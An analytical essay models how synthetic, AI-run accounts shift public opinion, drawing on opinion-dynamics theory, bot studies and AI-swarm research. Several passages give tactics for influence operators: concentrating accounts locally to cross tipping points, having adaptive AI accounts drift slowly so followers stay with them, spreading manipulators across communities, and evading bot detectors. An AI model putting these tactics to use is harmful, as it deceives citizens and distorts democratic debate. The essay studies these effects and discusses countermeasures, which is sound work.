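People do not all hear the same mix of voices. For example, exposure to the Russian accounts in 2016 was very uneven. Suppose that a tenth of the town gets 30% of its influence from synthetic voices, that everyone else gets none, and that $\lambda$ is again 0.2. If all residents talk to one another equally, average support falls from 0.70 to 0.63, the same as if everyone had a synthetic share of 3%. Support ends at 0.49 among the exposed residents and 0.64 among the others, so most of the drop in the average occurs among people who never saw a synthetic post. If the exposed residents talk only among themselves, their support falls to 0.32, but the town's average falls only to 0.66.

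Acemoglu and colleagues studied how network structure affects opinions when fixed speakers may disagree with one another. They found that in a large network where opinions mix quickly, each fixed speaker has about the same influence on nearly everyone, regardless of who listens to that speaker directly. This holds only if people have few links to fixed speakers, as one would expect if those speakers are parties, leaders and media outlets. If synthetic voices supply a large part of what people hear, the condition fails, and who listens to each speaker matters again.

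Yildiz and co-workers (2013) studied where a limited number of fixed speakers would have the most effect in the voter model. Ghaderi and Srikant (2012) considered the same question for an averaging model in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*. They concluded that people with very many contacts generally make the best fixed speakers, because they reach many others directly. New synthetic accounts have no followers, so an operator gains more from one popular account that repeats the message than from many obscure ones, unless the platform's ranking system shows the obscure accounts' posts to strangers.

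### An estimate from Twitter

*Detecting Bots and Assessing Their Impact in Social Networks* (Guenon des Mesnards, Hunter and colleagues, 2018) applied fixed-speaker theory to real accounts. A neural network scored tweets on three topics from 0 to 1, and a user's average score served as that user's opinion. The researchers treated users as fixed if their average was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9, or if the researchers' detection program flagged them as bots. They then calculated the equilibrium with and without the bots. At equilibrium, each non-fixed user's opinion equals the average opinion of the accounts they follow, weighted by how often each account posts.

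| Topic | Bots as a share of users | Effect of the bots on other users' average |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential race, 2016 | 0.5% | From 0.58 to 0.43, away from Trump |
| Brexit, 2018–19 | 5.6% | Almost none |
| Gilets Jaunes protests in France, 2019 | 12.0% | Large, towards the protesters |

The American result is surprising because pro-Trump bots outnumbered anti-Trump bots by 260 to 136. But the anti-Trump bots posted more, with a median of 475 tweets each, compared with 318 for the pro-Trump bots. When the researchers gave every user the same posting rate, adding the bots moved the average only from 0.23 to 0.25, in Trump's favour. The number of bots was therefore a poor guide to their effect in the model.

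These shifts come from a model, and nobody measured opinions with and without the bots. The researchers compared the equilibrium with the opinions in users' own tweets and found correlations of 0.43 for the American data and 0.78 for the other two topics. But people tend to follow accounts they agree with, which would produce a correlation even without any influence. In the model, users also have no innate opinions, so the fixed accounts determine everyone else's views, which is how half a per cent of users can move the average by 15 points. Eady and colleagues found no comparable effect in their survey during the same election, although they studied only the Russian accounts.

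The detection program looked for accounts that often retweet others but that few users retweet. Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues note that bots could evade it by writing their own posts and retweeting one another. The researchers considered this difficult but not impossible to automate, and language models have since made it easy.

### More speakers, fewer converts

Under bounded confidence, adding fixed speakers can reduce the number of people they win over. In one example, three residents start at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and follow the Hegselmann-Krause rule with a threshold of 0.24, while one fixed speaker stays at 1. At first only the resident at 0.8 hears the speaker. The average of 0.6, 0.8 and 1 is 0.8, so this resident initially does not move, stays in contact with the resident at 0.6 and gradually draws the other two upwards. By the ninth round all three hear the speaker, and they all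 end at 1.

With two fixed speakers at 1, the resident at 0.8 moves to 0.85 in the first round. The resident at 0.6 is then 0.25 away, just out of range, so the resident at 0.85 continues to 1 alone and the other two settle at 0.55.

In *Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders*, Hegselmann simulated 50 ordinary people and between 1 and 50 radicals whose opinions stayed fixed at 0.9. At some confidence thresholds, the number of converts fell as the number of radicals rose. At others, a few radicals converted nobody, a somewhat larger group converted everybody, and a still larger group converted fewer again. A single charismatic leader who counts as much as ten people has the same effect as ten radicals. Hegselmann ran each combination only once, from one evenly spaced starting arrangement of opinions, and warns that this could hide important effects. He and Krause developed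 the model further in 2015.

An extreme position can also win a speaker fewer converts, since fewer people hold views close enough to be influenced by it. *Social Influence of Competing Groups and Leaders in Opinion Dynamics* (Glass and Glass, 2020) reports many cases in which a medium-sized group with moderately extreme views did best against a rival.

This effect is not a reliable way to limit the influence of a flood of synthetic voices. It occurs only if people ignore opinions far from their own, and the Groningen students changed their opinions most when the disagreement was large.

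### Tipping points

In the averaging and voter models, even the smallest group of fixed speakers eventually wins everyone over if no other fixed speakers oppose it. In other models, the group has to reach a minimum size. Xie and co-workers studied one of these in 2011. Each person holds view A, view B or both. Someone who holds one view and hears the other adopts both, and someone who holds both and hears one drops the other. Everyone starts with B except a committed minority that always holds A.

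If the minority who always argue for A make up less than about 10% of the population, most people keep view B for a time that grows exponentially with population size. If the minority is larger, the whole population switches to A quickly. The threshold exists because people have to hear A twice to convert. When only one speaker in twenty argues for A, a person who has come to hold both views will almost certainly hear B next and return to holding only B.

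In 2018, Centola and co-workers looked for a tipping point among real people. They paid online groups of 20 to 30 participants to agree on a name for a pictured face. After each group had settled on a name, a minority working for the researchers pushed a different one. Minorities of about 25% or more changed the group's choice, while smaller ones generally failed.

These participants earned money by matching one another, so they had a reason to switch as soon as they expected others to, whereas supporters of a car ban lose little by disagreeing with their neighbours. The 25% figure is therefore better evidence about conventions, such as which words or hashtags people use, than about political opinions. It is also a share of the group, so it corresponds more closely to the synthetic share $b$ than to the share of posts in a thread. In the earlier example of a feed that was 31% synthetic, $b$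 was 0.09, just short of the threshold in Xie's model.

An operator can get around a threshold by concentrating its accounts in one place. Accounts that supply 5% of a town's conversation could supply 25% of the conversation in a neighbourhood that makes up a fifth of the total. If they changed opinion there and then moved on, whether the new view lasted would depend on how much the residents talked to the rest of the town.

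### Synthetic speakers that adapt

An AI account can read replies, concede a point, or start close to the reader's view and move away later. The averaging results change little if its concessions are small. Suppose A in the three-person example gives B's opinion a weight of 1% and its own 99%. A then has 94% of the long-run influence, and the group ends at 0.94 instead of 1.

In averaging models, a speaker's pull on a listener is proportional to the distance between their positions, so a speaker who takes a more moderate position only moves listeners more slowly. For a given synthetic share, the formula above with $q = 0$ therefore gives the largest fall in support that synthetic voices can cause. The fall could be larger only if adapting to readers also raised $b$, for example because readers pay more attention to someone who answers them.

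The results under bounded confidence do not survive. A stationary speaker at 1 cannot reach a person at 0.3 directly if the threshold is 0.2, but a speaker who starts at 0.4 and moves gradually to 1 can bring that person along. Bautista (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics with Manipulative Agents*, considers speakers of this kind, who want to change position drastically without losing the influence they already have. Under the Hegselmann-Krause rule, such speakers have to move slowly enough to keep their followers. If $m$ speakers move together by $v$ per round and $n$ followers share one opinion, the followers stay within the threshold $\varepsilon$ as long as

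$$v \le \varepsilon\,\frac{m}{m+n}$$

With 10 speakers, 20 followers and a threshold of 0.2, the speakers can move by at most about 0.07 per round without losing their followers. A larger group of speakers can move faster, so having more speakers becomes an advantage again. An AI account could also watch its audience and slow down whenever people stopped responding.

Adapting also helps if strong disagreement repels people. In the curve that Keijzer and colleagues fitted to their first Facebook study, a post pulls a reader most when it is about 40% of the scale away from the reader's position, and the pull disappears at about 80%. Both figures are very uncertain. On that curve, a speaker who always argued for the far end would move a distant opponent slightly in the wrong direction, while one who stayed 40 points ahead of each reader would move them about four points with the first post.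 To adapt this way, an operator would need only a rough idea of where each reader stands, which an AI account can often get from the reader's earlier posts.

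## Synthetic voices on both sides of a question

If synthetic voices all oppose the car ban, support for it falls. In the averaging models, an even split between supporting and opposing synthetic voices leaves opinion unchanged only under narrow conditions, which a town with a clear majority does not meet.

### Erosion of a majority

Take the earlier example, with average innate support $s$ of 0.7, a weight $\lambda$ of 0.2 on innate opinions and a synthetic share $b$ of 30%. If half the synthetic voices are in favour ($q$ = 0.5), the final average is

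$$x = \frac{0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.3 \times 0.5}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.26}{0.44} \approx 0.59$$

Support falls from 0.70 to 0.59 because the synthetic voices have an average position of 0.5 and the averaging rule pulls people towards it. The effect is the same whether all the voices are at 0.5 or half are at 0 and half at 1. Average support stays at 0.70 only if $q$ is also 0.70, so that the synthetic voices divide in the same proportion as the town.

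For balanced voices the formula reduces to

$$x - 0.5 = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)b}\,(s - 0.5)$$

In the example, the fraction is 0.2/0.44, so the majority keeps about 45% of its lead over an even split. A view with 30% support would rise to 41%, and an evenly divided town would stay evenly divided. The table gives the final average for an innate average of 0.7.

| Synthetic share | λ = 0 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 |
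|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

When residents write their own comments, the larger camp can usually write more. AI text costs both camps the same, so the mix of comments depends on how much each is willing to spend, and a camp with 30% of the residents can match the volume of one with 70%.

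How a lower average opinion affects a vote depends on how opinions are distributed. Suppose 70% of residents have an innate opinion of 1, the rest have 0, and everyone who ends above 0.5 votes for the ban. Without synthetic voices, supporters end at 0.76 and opponents at 0.56, so the vote is unanimous. With balanced voices, they end at 0.65 and 0.45, so the ban gets 70% of the vote. If every resident had an innate opinion of 0.7, all would end at 0.59 with balanced voices, and the vote would still be unanimous.

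### The exact condition for cancellation

Singh, Moharir and Saharsrabudhe (2026), in *Opinion Dynamics with Memory Loss and Communication Delays*, worked out when bots cancel in networks where some people have more influence than others. In their model, everyone says yes or no in each round, with a probability that depends on what they remember others saying. Without bots, everyone ends up with the same probability of saying yes, whatever the shape of the network. That probability is

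$$p^* = \frac{c_1}{1 - c_2 M}$$

where $M$ is the number of past statements a person remembers from each contact, $c_2$ is the effect of each remembered yes, and $c_1$ is a constant lean towards yes. In their simulations $c_1$ is 0.05, $c_2$ is 0.1 and $M$ is 5, so $p^*$ is 0.1.

A bot has a fixed strength $\eta$, its probability of saying yes. Singh and colleagues prove that adding a single bot raises everyone's probability of saying yes if and only if $\eta$ is greater than $p^*$, the probability without the bot. A bot that says no 60% of the time can therefore still make people more likely to say yes. If it supplies a fifth of the influence on each person in a population where $p^*$ is 0.1, their formula gives a new probability of 0.2.

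Several bots cancel exactly when

$$\sum_k w_{ik}\,(\eta_k - p^*) = 0 \quad \text{for every person } i$$

where $w_{ik}$ is the influence weight of bot $k$ on person $i$. For each person, in other words, the bots' strengths must average $p^*$, weighted by their influence on that person. If $p^*$ is 0.7, a bot that always says no is 0.7 away and one that always says yes is only 0.3 away, so the yes bot needs 7/3 of the no bot's weight with every resident who hears them.

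The bots must also share an audience. In the example with two people and two bots, Singh and colleagues find that the bots can cancel each other out only if they reach the same single person, or reach both people in the same proportions. Otherwise, the only solution is for each bot to have a strength of exactly $p^*$, so that it behaves like an ordinary resident and changes nothing.

The proofs assume that everyone has the same $c_1$ and $c_2$. If these values vary between people, each person has their own bot-free probability, which has no simple formula. An operator who wanted exact cancellation in a real town would have a separate target for each resident.

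Voices that disagree about a policy can still agree about something else. *Carthago Delenda Est* (Low, Fung and colleagues, 2024) simulates influence operations in which posts carry a stance and sometimes also a theme, a framing that can accompany any stance. One simulated tactic is to support several stances at once to spread a theme through all of them. In the car-ban thread, posts on both sides could claim that developers have bribed the council, so that $q$ is 0.5 for the ban but 1 for the bribery. If residents' innate belief in the bribery averages 0.2, the averaging formula with the same $\lambda$ and $b$ raises it to 0.64. This assumes that every synthetic post makes the accusation and that people respond to accusations as they do to opinions about traffic.

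### Sorted delivery

Opposing voices can cancel in the town's average without cancelling for any resident. Take two groups of equal size with innate averages of 0.6 and 0.4, whose members hear residents of both groups equally. The town's average is 0.5. With $\lambda$ = 0.2 and no synthetic voices, the groups end at

$$0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.52 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.48$$

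which is 0.04 apart. Now let synthetic voices supply 30% of what people hear, and let each group hear only those from its own side:

$$0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times (0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 1) = 0.64$$
$$0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times (0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0) = 0.36$$

The gap is now 0.28, seven times as large as before, but the town's average is still 0.5. A survey that reported only the average would show no effect.

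Partial sorting also widens the gap, which is $0.04 + 0.24\,(q_1 - q_2)$, where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the fractions of favourable voices among the synthetic voices that each group hears. If 70% of the synthetic voices each group hears come from its own side, the gap is about 0.14.

The effect also depends on how much the groups talk to each other. The table gives the final gap for both cases.

| Who hears whom | No synthetic voices | Same balanced mix for everyone | Own side only |
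|---|---|---|---|
| Residents hear both groups equally | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Residents hear only their own group | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.64 |

In the second row, balanced voices bring the groups closer together, because they are the only outside influence that reaches either one.

*Opinion dynamics on directed complex networks* (Fraiman, Lin and Olvera-Cravioto, 2024) reports a similar result for large networks in which listening can be one-way. Each person updates their opinion by averaging their contacts' opinions with outside signals that represent the media. In one simulation, 1,000 people each listened to about 30 others, and the signals matched each person's innate leaning and made up nearly half of each update. Opinions split into two clusters, around −0.37 and 0.37 on a scale from −1 to 1. In another simulation, everyone received signals of −1 and 1 at random, and opinions gathered near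 the middle.

The random signals also had much less weight, so the two simulations alone do not show that sorting made the difference, but the formula does. If $d$ is the weight of the signals, people's characteristics explain a part of the variance in opinions equal to $d^2$ times the variance between people in the average signal they receive. This is zero when everyone gets the same mix, however large $d$ is. Heavily weighted random signals would still scatter people's opinions, but in a way unrelated to their characteristics.

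Under bounded confidence, listeners respond only to opinions close enough to their own. Suppose three residents hold opinions of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the confidence threshold is 0.25, and fixed speakers at 0 and 1 address everybody. The resident at 0.9 ignores the speaker at 0, averages with the one at 1 and moves to 0.95, then continues towards 1. The resident at 0.1 moves towards 0 in the same way, and the resident at 0.5 ignores both speakers. Without the speakers, none of the residents would move, because their opinions are more than 0.25 apart.

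Engagement ranking may instead show people the opposing side's voices, since posts that contradict readers tend to draw replies. If each group heard only the opposing side's synthetic voices, the formula would put the first group at 0.40 and the second at 0.60, swapping their positions. Real groups are unlikely to do this. The averaging rule leaves out people's resistance to opponents' arguments, and that omission matters most here.

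### A few fixed speakers or many

In the averaging formula only the synthetic share counts, so it makes no difference whether three accounts supply it or three thousand. In the voter model the number of fixed speakers matters in itself. Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007), in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, studied a population in which everyone can meet everyone and $Z$ people on each side never change their minds. Neither view can ever win, and the share in favour wanders indefinitely. When the fixed speakers are a tiny fraction of the population, the share $x$ follows a Beta($Z$, $Z$) distribution in the long run:

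$$f(x) \propto x^{Z-1}(1-x)^{Z-1}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{2Z+1}}$$

| Fixed speakers on each side | Standard deviation | Range of the share in favour 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 2.5% to 97.5% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 29% to 71% |
| 100 | 0.035 | 43% to 57% |

If each side has one fixed speaker, who never changes position, every level of support is equally likely in the long run, so opinion swings across the whole range. With a hundred on each side, opinion stays near an even split. The result does not depend on population size, so those 200 accounts would keep opinion as close to an even split in a city of ten million as in a town of 100,000, although they make up only 0.002% of the city.

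This takes them a long time, however. The expected share in favour moves halfway to an even split in about $0.69N/2Z$ rounds, where $N$ is the population and a round is long enough for each person to copy someone once. With 100 speakers on each side, that is about 350 rounds in the town and 35,000 in the city. If everyone copied an opinion once a day, a 70% majority would fall to 60% in about a year in the town and in 95 years in the city. The delay therefore depends on the fixed speakers' share of the population, although the size of the eventual swings in opinion depends on their number.

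Nothing in this model anchors people to an innate opinion, so the original majority eventually disappears. If the two sides have unequal numbers of fixed speakers, the average share of people in favour equals the share of fixed speakers in favour. With 60 fixed speakers for the ban and 40 against, the average is 60% in favour, whatever the town thought at the start.

Mobilia and colleagues point out that the swings resemble US presidential elections, in which the winner's share ranged from about 48% to 61% in the contests they considered. They suggest that fixed voters on both sides may be why so many democracies have small majorities. The resemblance is weak evidence for this, because parties that adjust their policies to win votes would also produce close elections.

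They also varied the distance between two opposing fixed speakers on a grid where people copy only their immediate neighbours. Speakers placed far apart kept opinion mixed. Speakers placed side by side largely neutralized each other, and the population spent most of its time near agreement on one view or the other. This is consistent with Singh and colleagues' finding that opposing voices have to reach the same people to cancel out.

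In real networks, people also drop contacts and find new ones. *Role of Zealots on the Adaptive Voter Model* (Cheung, Liu and Szeto, 2021) allows for this and finds that the time opinion takes to settle grows exponentially with the population's size when ordinary people dominate, but does not depend on size when fixed speakers dominate. A large society with few fixed speakers might therefore never reach the long-run state that the formulas describe.

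### Two committed minorities

Starnini and colleagues describe a nonlinear version of the voter model. In this model, the distribution of opinion has a single peak once the fixed speakers exceed a critical level, and most other people are on the side with more fixed speakers.

The 10% tipping point for a single committed minority comes from a model in which people can hold view A, view B or both. Xie, Emenheiser and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of opinions on social networks*, added a second minority committed to the opposite view. If each minority makes up a fraction $p$ of the population and everyone else starts with B, the lead of B over A settles at

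$$\sqrt{1 - 6p - p^2}$$

In this model, B leads by 84 percentage points when 5% are committed to each side, by 62 when 10% are, and by 28 when 15% are. The lead reaches zero at $p = \sqrt{10} - 3$, or about 16.2%. Above that level only an even split is stable, so neither side can keep a majority.

When less than 16.2% of a network is committed to each side, a slight imbalance can have a large effect. Xie and colleagues simulated a network of 200 people who began with view B. With 10% committed to each side, B was still dominant after 2,500 steps. When they raised A's committed share to 12.5%, the network flipped to A within 250 steps. The lead A needs to cause a flip shrinks as B's committed share grows, and it disappears at 16.2%. When more than 16.2% are committed to B, no sudden flip occurs, and adding people committed to A brings only gradual gains.

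If 10% of a population consists of synthetic voices committed to one side of a question and 12.5% consists of synthetic voices committed to the other, 22.5% of the population is synthetic. That share is high for all the voices that influence a person, but plausible for a single online forum.

### Counter-bots and placement

Singh and colleagues suggest using their condition to design counter-bots, which would neutralize a detected campaign by arguing for the other side. The averaging formula gives the number of comments this would take. Suppose opponents of the ban post 30 synthetic comments for every 70 that residents write, and all comments have equal weight.

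| Synthetic comments against | Synthetic comments for | Synthetic share | Final support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 30% | 0.32 |
| 30 | 30 | 46% | 0.57 |
| 30 | 70 | 59% | 0.70 |

Matching the opponents' volume brings back only about two thirds of the lost support. Full recovery takes 70 supporting comments, and synthetic comments then make up most of the discussion. The defenders have to know that innate support is 0.7, which is hard to measure once the campaign has started. They also have to reach the same readers in the same proportions. If the platform removed the 30 opposing comments instead, support would return to 0.70 and the synthetic share would fall to zero.

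Fraiman and colleagues argue that bots offset one another across a network if they attach to people at random and are equally likely to hold either extreme view. When they simulated 800 people and 200 bots, with all the bots on one side, the whole distribution of opinion shifted towards the bots. A person in that network hears about six bots on average. If the bots were evenly divided, most people would still hear more bots from one side than the other. Someone who heard exactly six would have a 31% chance of hearing three from each side and a 22% chance of a split of five to one or six to none.

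A bot can influence a group through one popular person. Singh and colleagues compare a bot that influences only a hub, a person everyone else listens to, with a bot that influences everyone directly. With their simulation settings and a bot that says yes 80% of the time, the hub's opinion rises from 0.10 to 0.33 in both cases. Everyone else's opinion also rises to 0.33 if the bot reaches them directly, but only to 0.22 if it reaches just the hub, so a single connection has about half the effect on them.

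Hubs, the users with the most connections, are less useful to an operator who wants to divide people. *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan, 2026) used language models to play the users of networks taken from Twitter and Reddit. At each step one user writes a post, and the users who see it revise their opinions. Up to six users became manipulators, who took the extreme version of the side they already leaned towards and posted far more often. Polarization, measured as the variance of opinions, rose most when the manipulators were spread across communities on both sides. Choosing hubs as manipulators worked less well, probably because their posts reach both camps. Manipulators who never changed their minds also had much more effect than those who could still be influenced.

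The researchers then tested ways to reverse the polarization. Neutral moderators always posted balanced content, while contrarian moderators argued against whatever view was dominant around them. Both kinds reduced polarization, and contrarians generally did better in highly polarized networks. Without manipulators, however, contrarians could increase polarization by bringing extreme views to moderate users. Network-wide rules, such as filtering extreme posts or adding ties between strangers, also helped. Getting everyone to post more had a notable effect, which makes sense because it reduces the manipulators' share of the conversation. These measures generally did not return polarization to its original level.

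Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues found the same broad pattern with three language models, though its size and speed varied. The simulated users may still be easier or harder to persuade than people, so the ranking of strategies is more informative than the amount of polarization.

Neutral speakers also help in the Friedkin-Johnsen model. Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2024), in *Do Stubborn Users Always Cause More Polarization and Disagreement?*, use an index that adds the variance of opinions to the disagreement between connected people. They prove that the index rises when everyone becomes more stubborn by the same amount, but falls when only a neutral person does. In their experiments it sometimes also fell when a dissenter inside a like-minded community became more stubborn. Neutral here means holding the population's average opinion. A moderator who always takes the midpoint of the scale in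 a town with 70% support would lower that support, just as equal numbers of synthetic voices on both sides do.

### Evidence from people

Donati and Song's experiments are the closest to the car-ban thread, but they measured the effect of mixed comments only on engagement. If six comments have a total weight of 0.075, as their donation results imply, three comments on each side would lower donations from 73% to about 71%. Reliably detecting so small a change would require roughly 10,000 people in each group, compared with about 1,300 in their survey experiment. Their results are therefore compatible with the predicted erosion of a majority but do not test it.

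Some evidence conflicts with simple averaging. Banisch and Shamon gave people a balanced mix of arguments, and a model with biased processing fitted their responses better than one without it. People who process arguments this way give more weight to those that fit their existing views, so a balanced flood of arguments pulls them less towards the middle than the formula predicts.

The AI persuasion experiments suggest that the gap of 0.28 under sorted delivery is too large, because chatbots that agreed with participants had little effect on them. Part of the reason, though, is that participants near the top of the scale had little room to move, while a group at 0.6 has more. Like-minded participants in Hobolt's video discussions became more extreme, so agreement among real people may have an effect that a single agreeable chatbot does not.

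Centola's experiment on tipping points used one committed minority in each group, so it does not test the prediction about two. The same design could test that prediction with two paid minorities that push different names. In a group of 25, the model of Xie and colleagues predicts that two people on each side would leave the established name in place, and that five on each side would split the group. The model's 16.2% threshold may not carry over to real groups. *Network resilience* (2020), a review of tipping points in networks, notes that the predicted threshold in Centola's study depends strongly on how many past interactions people remember.

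## Many accounts, one source

The calculations above count each account as a separate source, but one operator can run all of them. What readers lose when one does depends on why separate sources are useful.

### Independent and shared errors

Suppose residents estimate how much the car ban would change shops' takings, and each estimate is typically off by 20 percentage points. If the errors are independent, high and low guesses largely cancel, and the typical error of the average is 20 points divided by the square root of the number of people. For 100 people, that is 2 points.

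If everyone has read the same mistaken newspaper article, part of each error is common to all of them, and averaging cannot remove it. The correlation $\rho$ measures how alike two people's errors are, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. If each of $n$ estimates has variance $\sigma^2$ (the square of the typical error) and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

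$$\frac{\sigma^2\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}{n}$$

The average of $n$ independent estimates has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources, the number of independent voices that would be equally informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived limits of this kind for sources whose errors are correlated. However many sources there are, the effective number of independent sources cannot exceed $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors.

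| Voices | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.3, increasing the number of residents from 100 to 1,000 reduces the typical error only from 11.1 points to 11.0. *Odds Law* (2026), a paper on how groups solve problems reliably, uses the same formula to show that at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand-member committee is equivalent to about ten independent voters.

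Copied estimates also reduce the benefit of averaging the independent ones. Suppose 100 residents make estimates with independent errors, and 200 accounts all repeat one operator's estimate, which is no less accurate than anyone else's. A plain average gives the operator two thirds of the weight and is only about as accurate as an average of 2.2 independent estimates, compared with 100 for the residents alone. A reader who knew which accounts belonged to the operator could avoid this loss by counting them as one person.

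Whether to ban cars is partly a matter of preference, so it has no single correct answer, but readers may still treat a thread about it as a rough poll. If 300 randomly chosen residents wrote the replies, the share in favour would be accurate to within about 6 points. If the 300 replies carry only as much information as 3.3 independent ones, the margin of error is more than 50 points.

Majority votes need a different calculation. Suppose each voter is right 60% of the time. A majority of 101 independent voters is wrong only about 2% of the time, and the error rate approaches zero as the group grows. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) gives the error rate that remains in a very large group when the voters' underlying judgements are correlated:

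$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $p$ is the chance that one voter is right and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $p = 0.6$ and $\rho = 0.3$, the majority is wrong 32% of the time, which is not much better than one voter's 40%. The remaining error also depends on how the correlation arises. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) considers a group whose members all copy one common signal with some probability and otherwise decide independently. If they copy 30% of the time, a very large majority is wrong only when the common signal is, or 12% of the time. An occasional shared mistake therefore does less harm to a vote than a constant shared leaning.

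### Influence in a network

In the DeGroot model, the final opinion is an average of everyone's starting estimates, weighted by each person's long-run influence. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, assume that the starting estimates are independent and correct on average. They prove that a growing society converges on the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero. Otherwise, that person's error stays in the final opinion however many others take part. If A, B and C from the earlier example had independent errors of the same typical size, their influence shares of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 would make their final opinion about as accurate as an equal average of 2.7 independent estimates.

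When contacts are mutual and people give all their contacts equal weight, a person's share of the long-run influence is their number of contacts divided by the sum of everyone's contact counts. Suppose 10,000 residents have 50 contacts each among themselves, and 20 new accounts each gain 5,000 residents as contacts. Each account then has 0.7% of the influence. If 20 different people run the accounts, the final opinion is as accurate as the average of about 900 independent estimates. If one operator runs them all, that operator has 14% of the influence, and the final opinion is only as accurate as the average of about 49.

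No single account looks dominant in this example, so checking only the most influential account would reveal little wrong. The example fails the theorem's other requirement, that starting estimates be independent. Jackson and Golub also give conditions that guarantee accuracy. One is balance, which requires that no small group receive vastly more attention from the rest of society than it gives back, and accounts that never change their position give none back.

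### The argument about synthetic consensus

Synthetic consensus is a false appearance that many independent people agree. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha et al., *Science*, 2026) argues that AI makes synthetic consensus much easier to produce. The paper defines a swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep their own identities and memories and coordinate towards a shared goal while varying their tone and content. The accounts also adapt to responses in real time, need little human oversight and work across platforms. Older networks were often detectable because many accounts posted the same text at the same time.

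One argument is that a swarm of AI accounts plants the same claim in communities that have little contact with each other, and the accounts like one another's posts. Members of each community see what looks like spontaneous agreement, even between political camps. They give more weight to what their peers seem to think than to the evidence, and some repeat the claim. The crowd then loses the independence that made its combined judgement useful.

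| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| AI writes credible propaganda at low cost | Documented |
| Fake accounts repeat a message to simulate agreement | Documented for simple botnets |
| Thousands of AI personas coordinate with little human oversight | Projected; the component technologies exist |
| The same claim appears to have support across separate communities | Projected |
| Readers treat the agreement as a reason to change their views | Partly tested in small experiments |
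| Readers spread the claim, and the crowd becomes less accurate | The arithmetic is sound; the scale is projected |

Schroeder and colleagues call the harms they describe "conditional claims", which depend on how platforms rank, moderate and earn money from posts.

The real cases in the *Science* article support only parts of the argument. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, but a deepfake works by looking authentic, whereas synthetic consensus depends on many accounts appearing to agree. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network is closer to synthetic consensus because it duplicates articles across hundreds of websites. But few people visit those sites, and their main visitors appear to be programs that collect training text for language models. Schroeder and colleagues think the 2016 Russian operation on Twitter, which failed to shift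 opinions, illustrates the limits of human labour, and that AI could remove those limits. That is plausible, but the operation also reached mainly people who already agreed, and using AI to write posts does not by itself change who sees them.

They also name things that could limit the harm. People may move to smaller communities or rely more on professional journalism, and platforms have a commercial reason to act before users leave.

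### Noticing that sources repeat

People have trouble with repeated information even without AI. Jackson and Golub cite an experiment on three-person networks in which participants learned fairly well in some circumstances but were poor at evaluating repeated observations and indirect information of uncertain origin. A 2018 study of 45 blogs that denied climate science found that 80% relied on a single blog about polar bears, whose author had done no original research on the subject.

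In a 2019 experiment by Yousif, Aboody and Keil, people read several articles supporting a claim. For some participants each article cited a different expert, and for others every article cited the same one. Confidence in the claim rose in both groups. In a later experiment by Alister and colleagues with mock social media posts, independent experts had a small average advantage, but only 23% of participants consistently preferred them.

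Earlier studies used few repetitions, so Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, showed people up to ten supporting posts. Participants first read one post for and one against genetically modified crops. They then read three sets of three posts, all on the same side, and rated their confidence after each set. Every post came from a different news account, but for half the participants all the supporting posts cited the same expert. In the first experiment, with 132 people, confidence rose equally in both groups after the first three posts. It then levelled off among those who kept seeing the same expert but continued to rise among those who saw new ones. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, with 146 people and posts against the crops.

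Readers can therefore discount repetition once they notice it. But the experiment made it easy to notice, because every post showed the expert's name and the researchers excluded participants who failed a memory check on the names. Synthetic accounts have different names and wording, so a thread written by one operator would look like the work of ten separate experts, the condition in which confidence kept rising. Connor Desai and colleagues also chose a topic on which most people have no strong views, so committed supporters or opponents of a car ban might respond less.

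### Several AI speakers against one

Other experiments keep the arguments the same and vary the number of speakers. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents, which agreed with them on one topic and disagreed on the other. The arguments and their order were the same regardless of the number of agents, and groups of agents took turns presenting them.

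When the agents disagreed with the participant, three agents moved opinions 0.51 points towards their side on a six-point scale, while a single agent moved them 0.16 points the other way. Only the number of apparent speakers changed, and the difference was about 13% of the scale's length. Five agents did not move opinions significantly more than one, although participants felt significantly more pressure to agree. Song and colleagues suggest that people resisted because five opponents felt like a threat to their freedom to decide. When the agents agreed with the participant, opinions became more extreme with five agents than with three.

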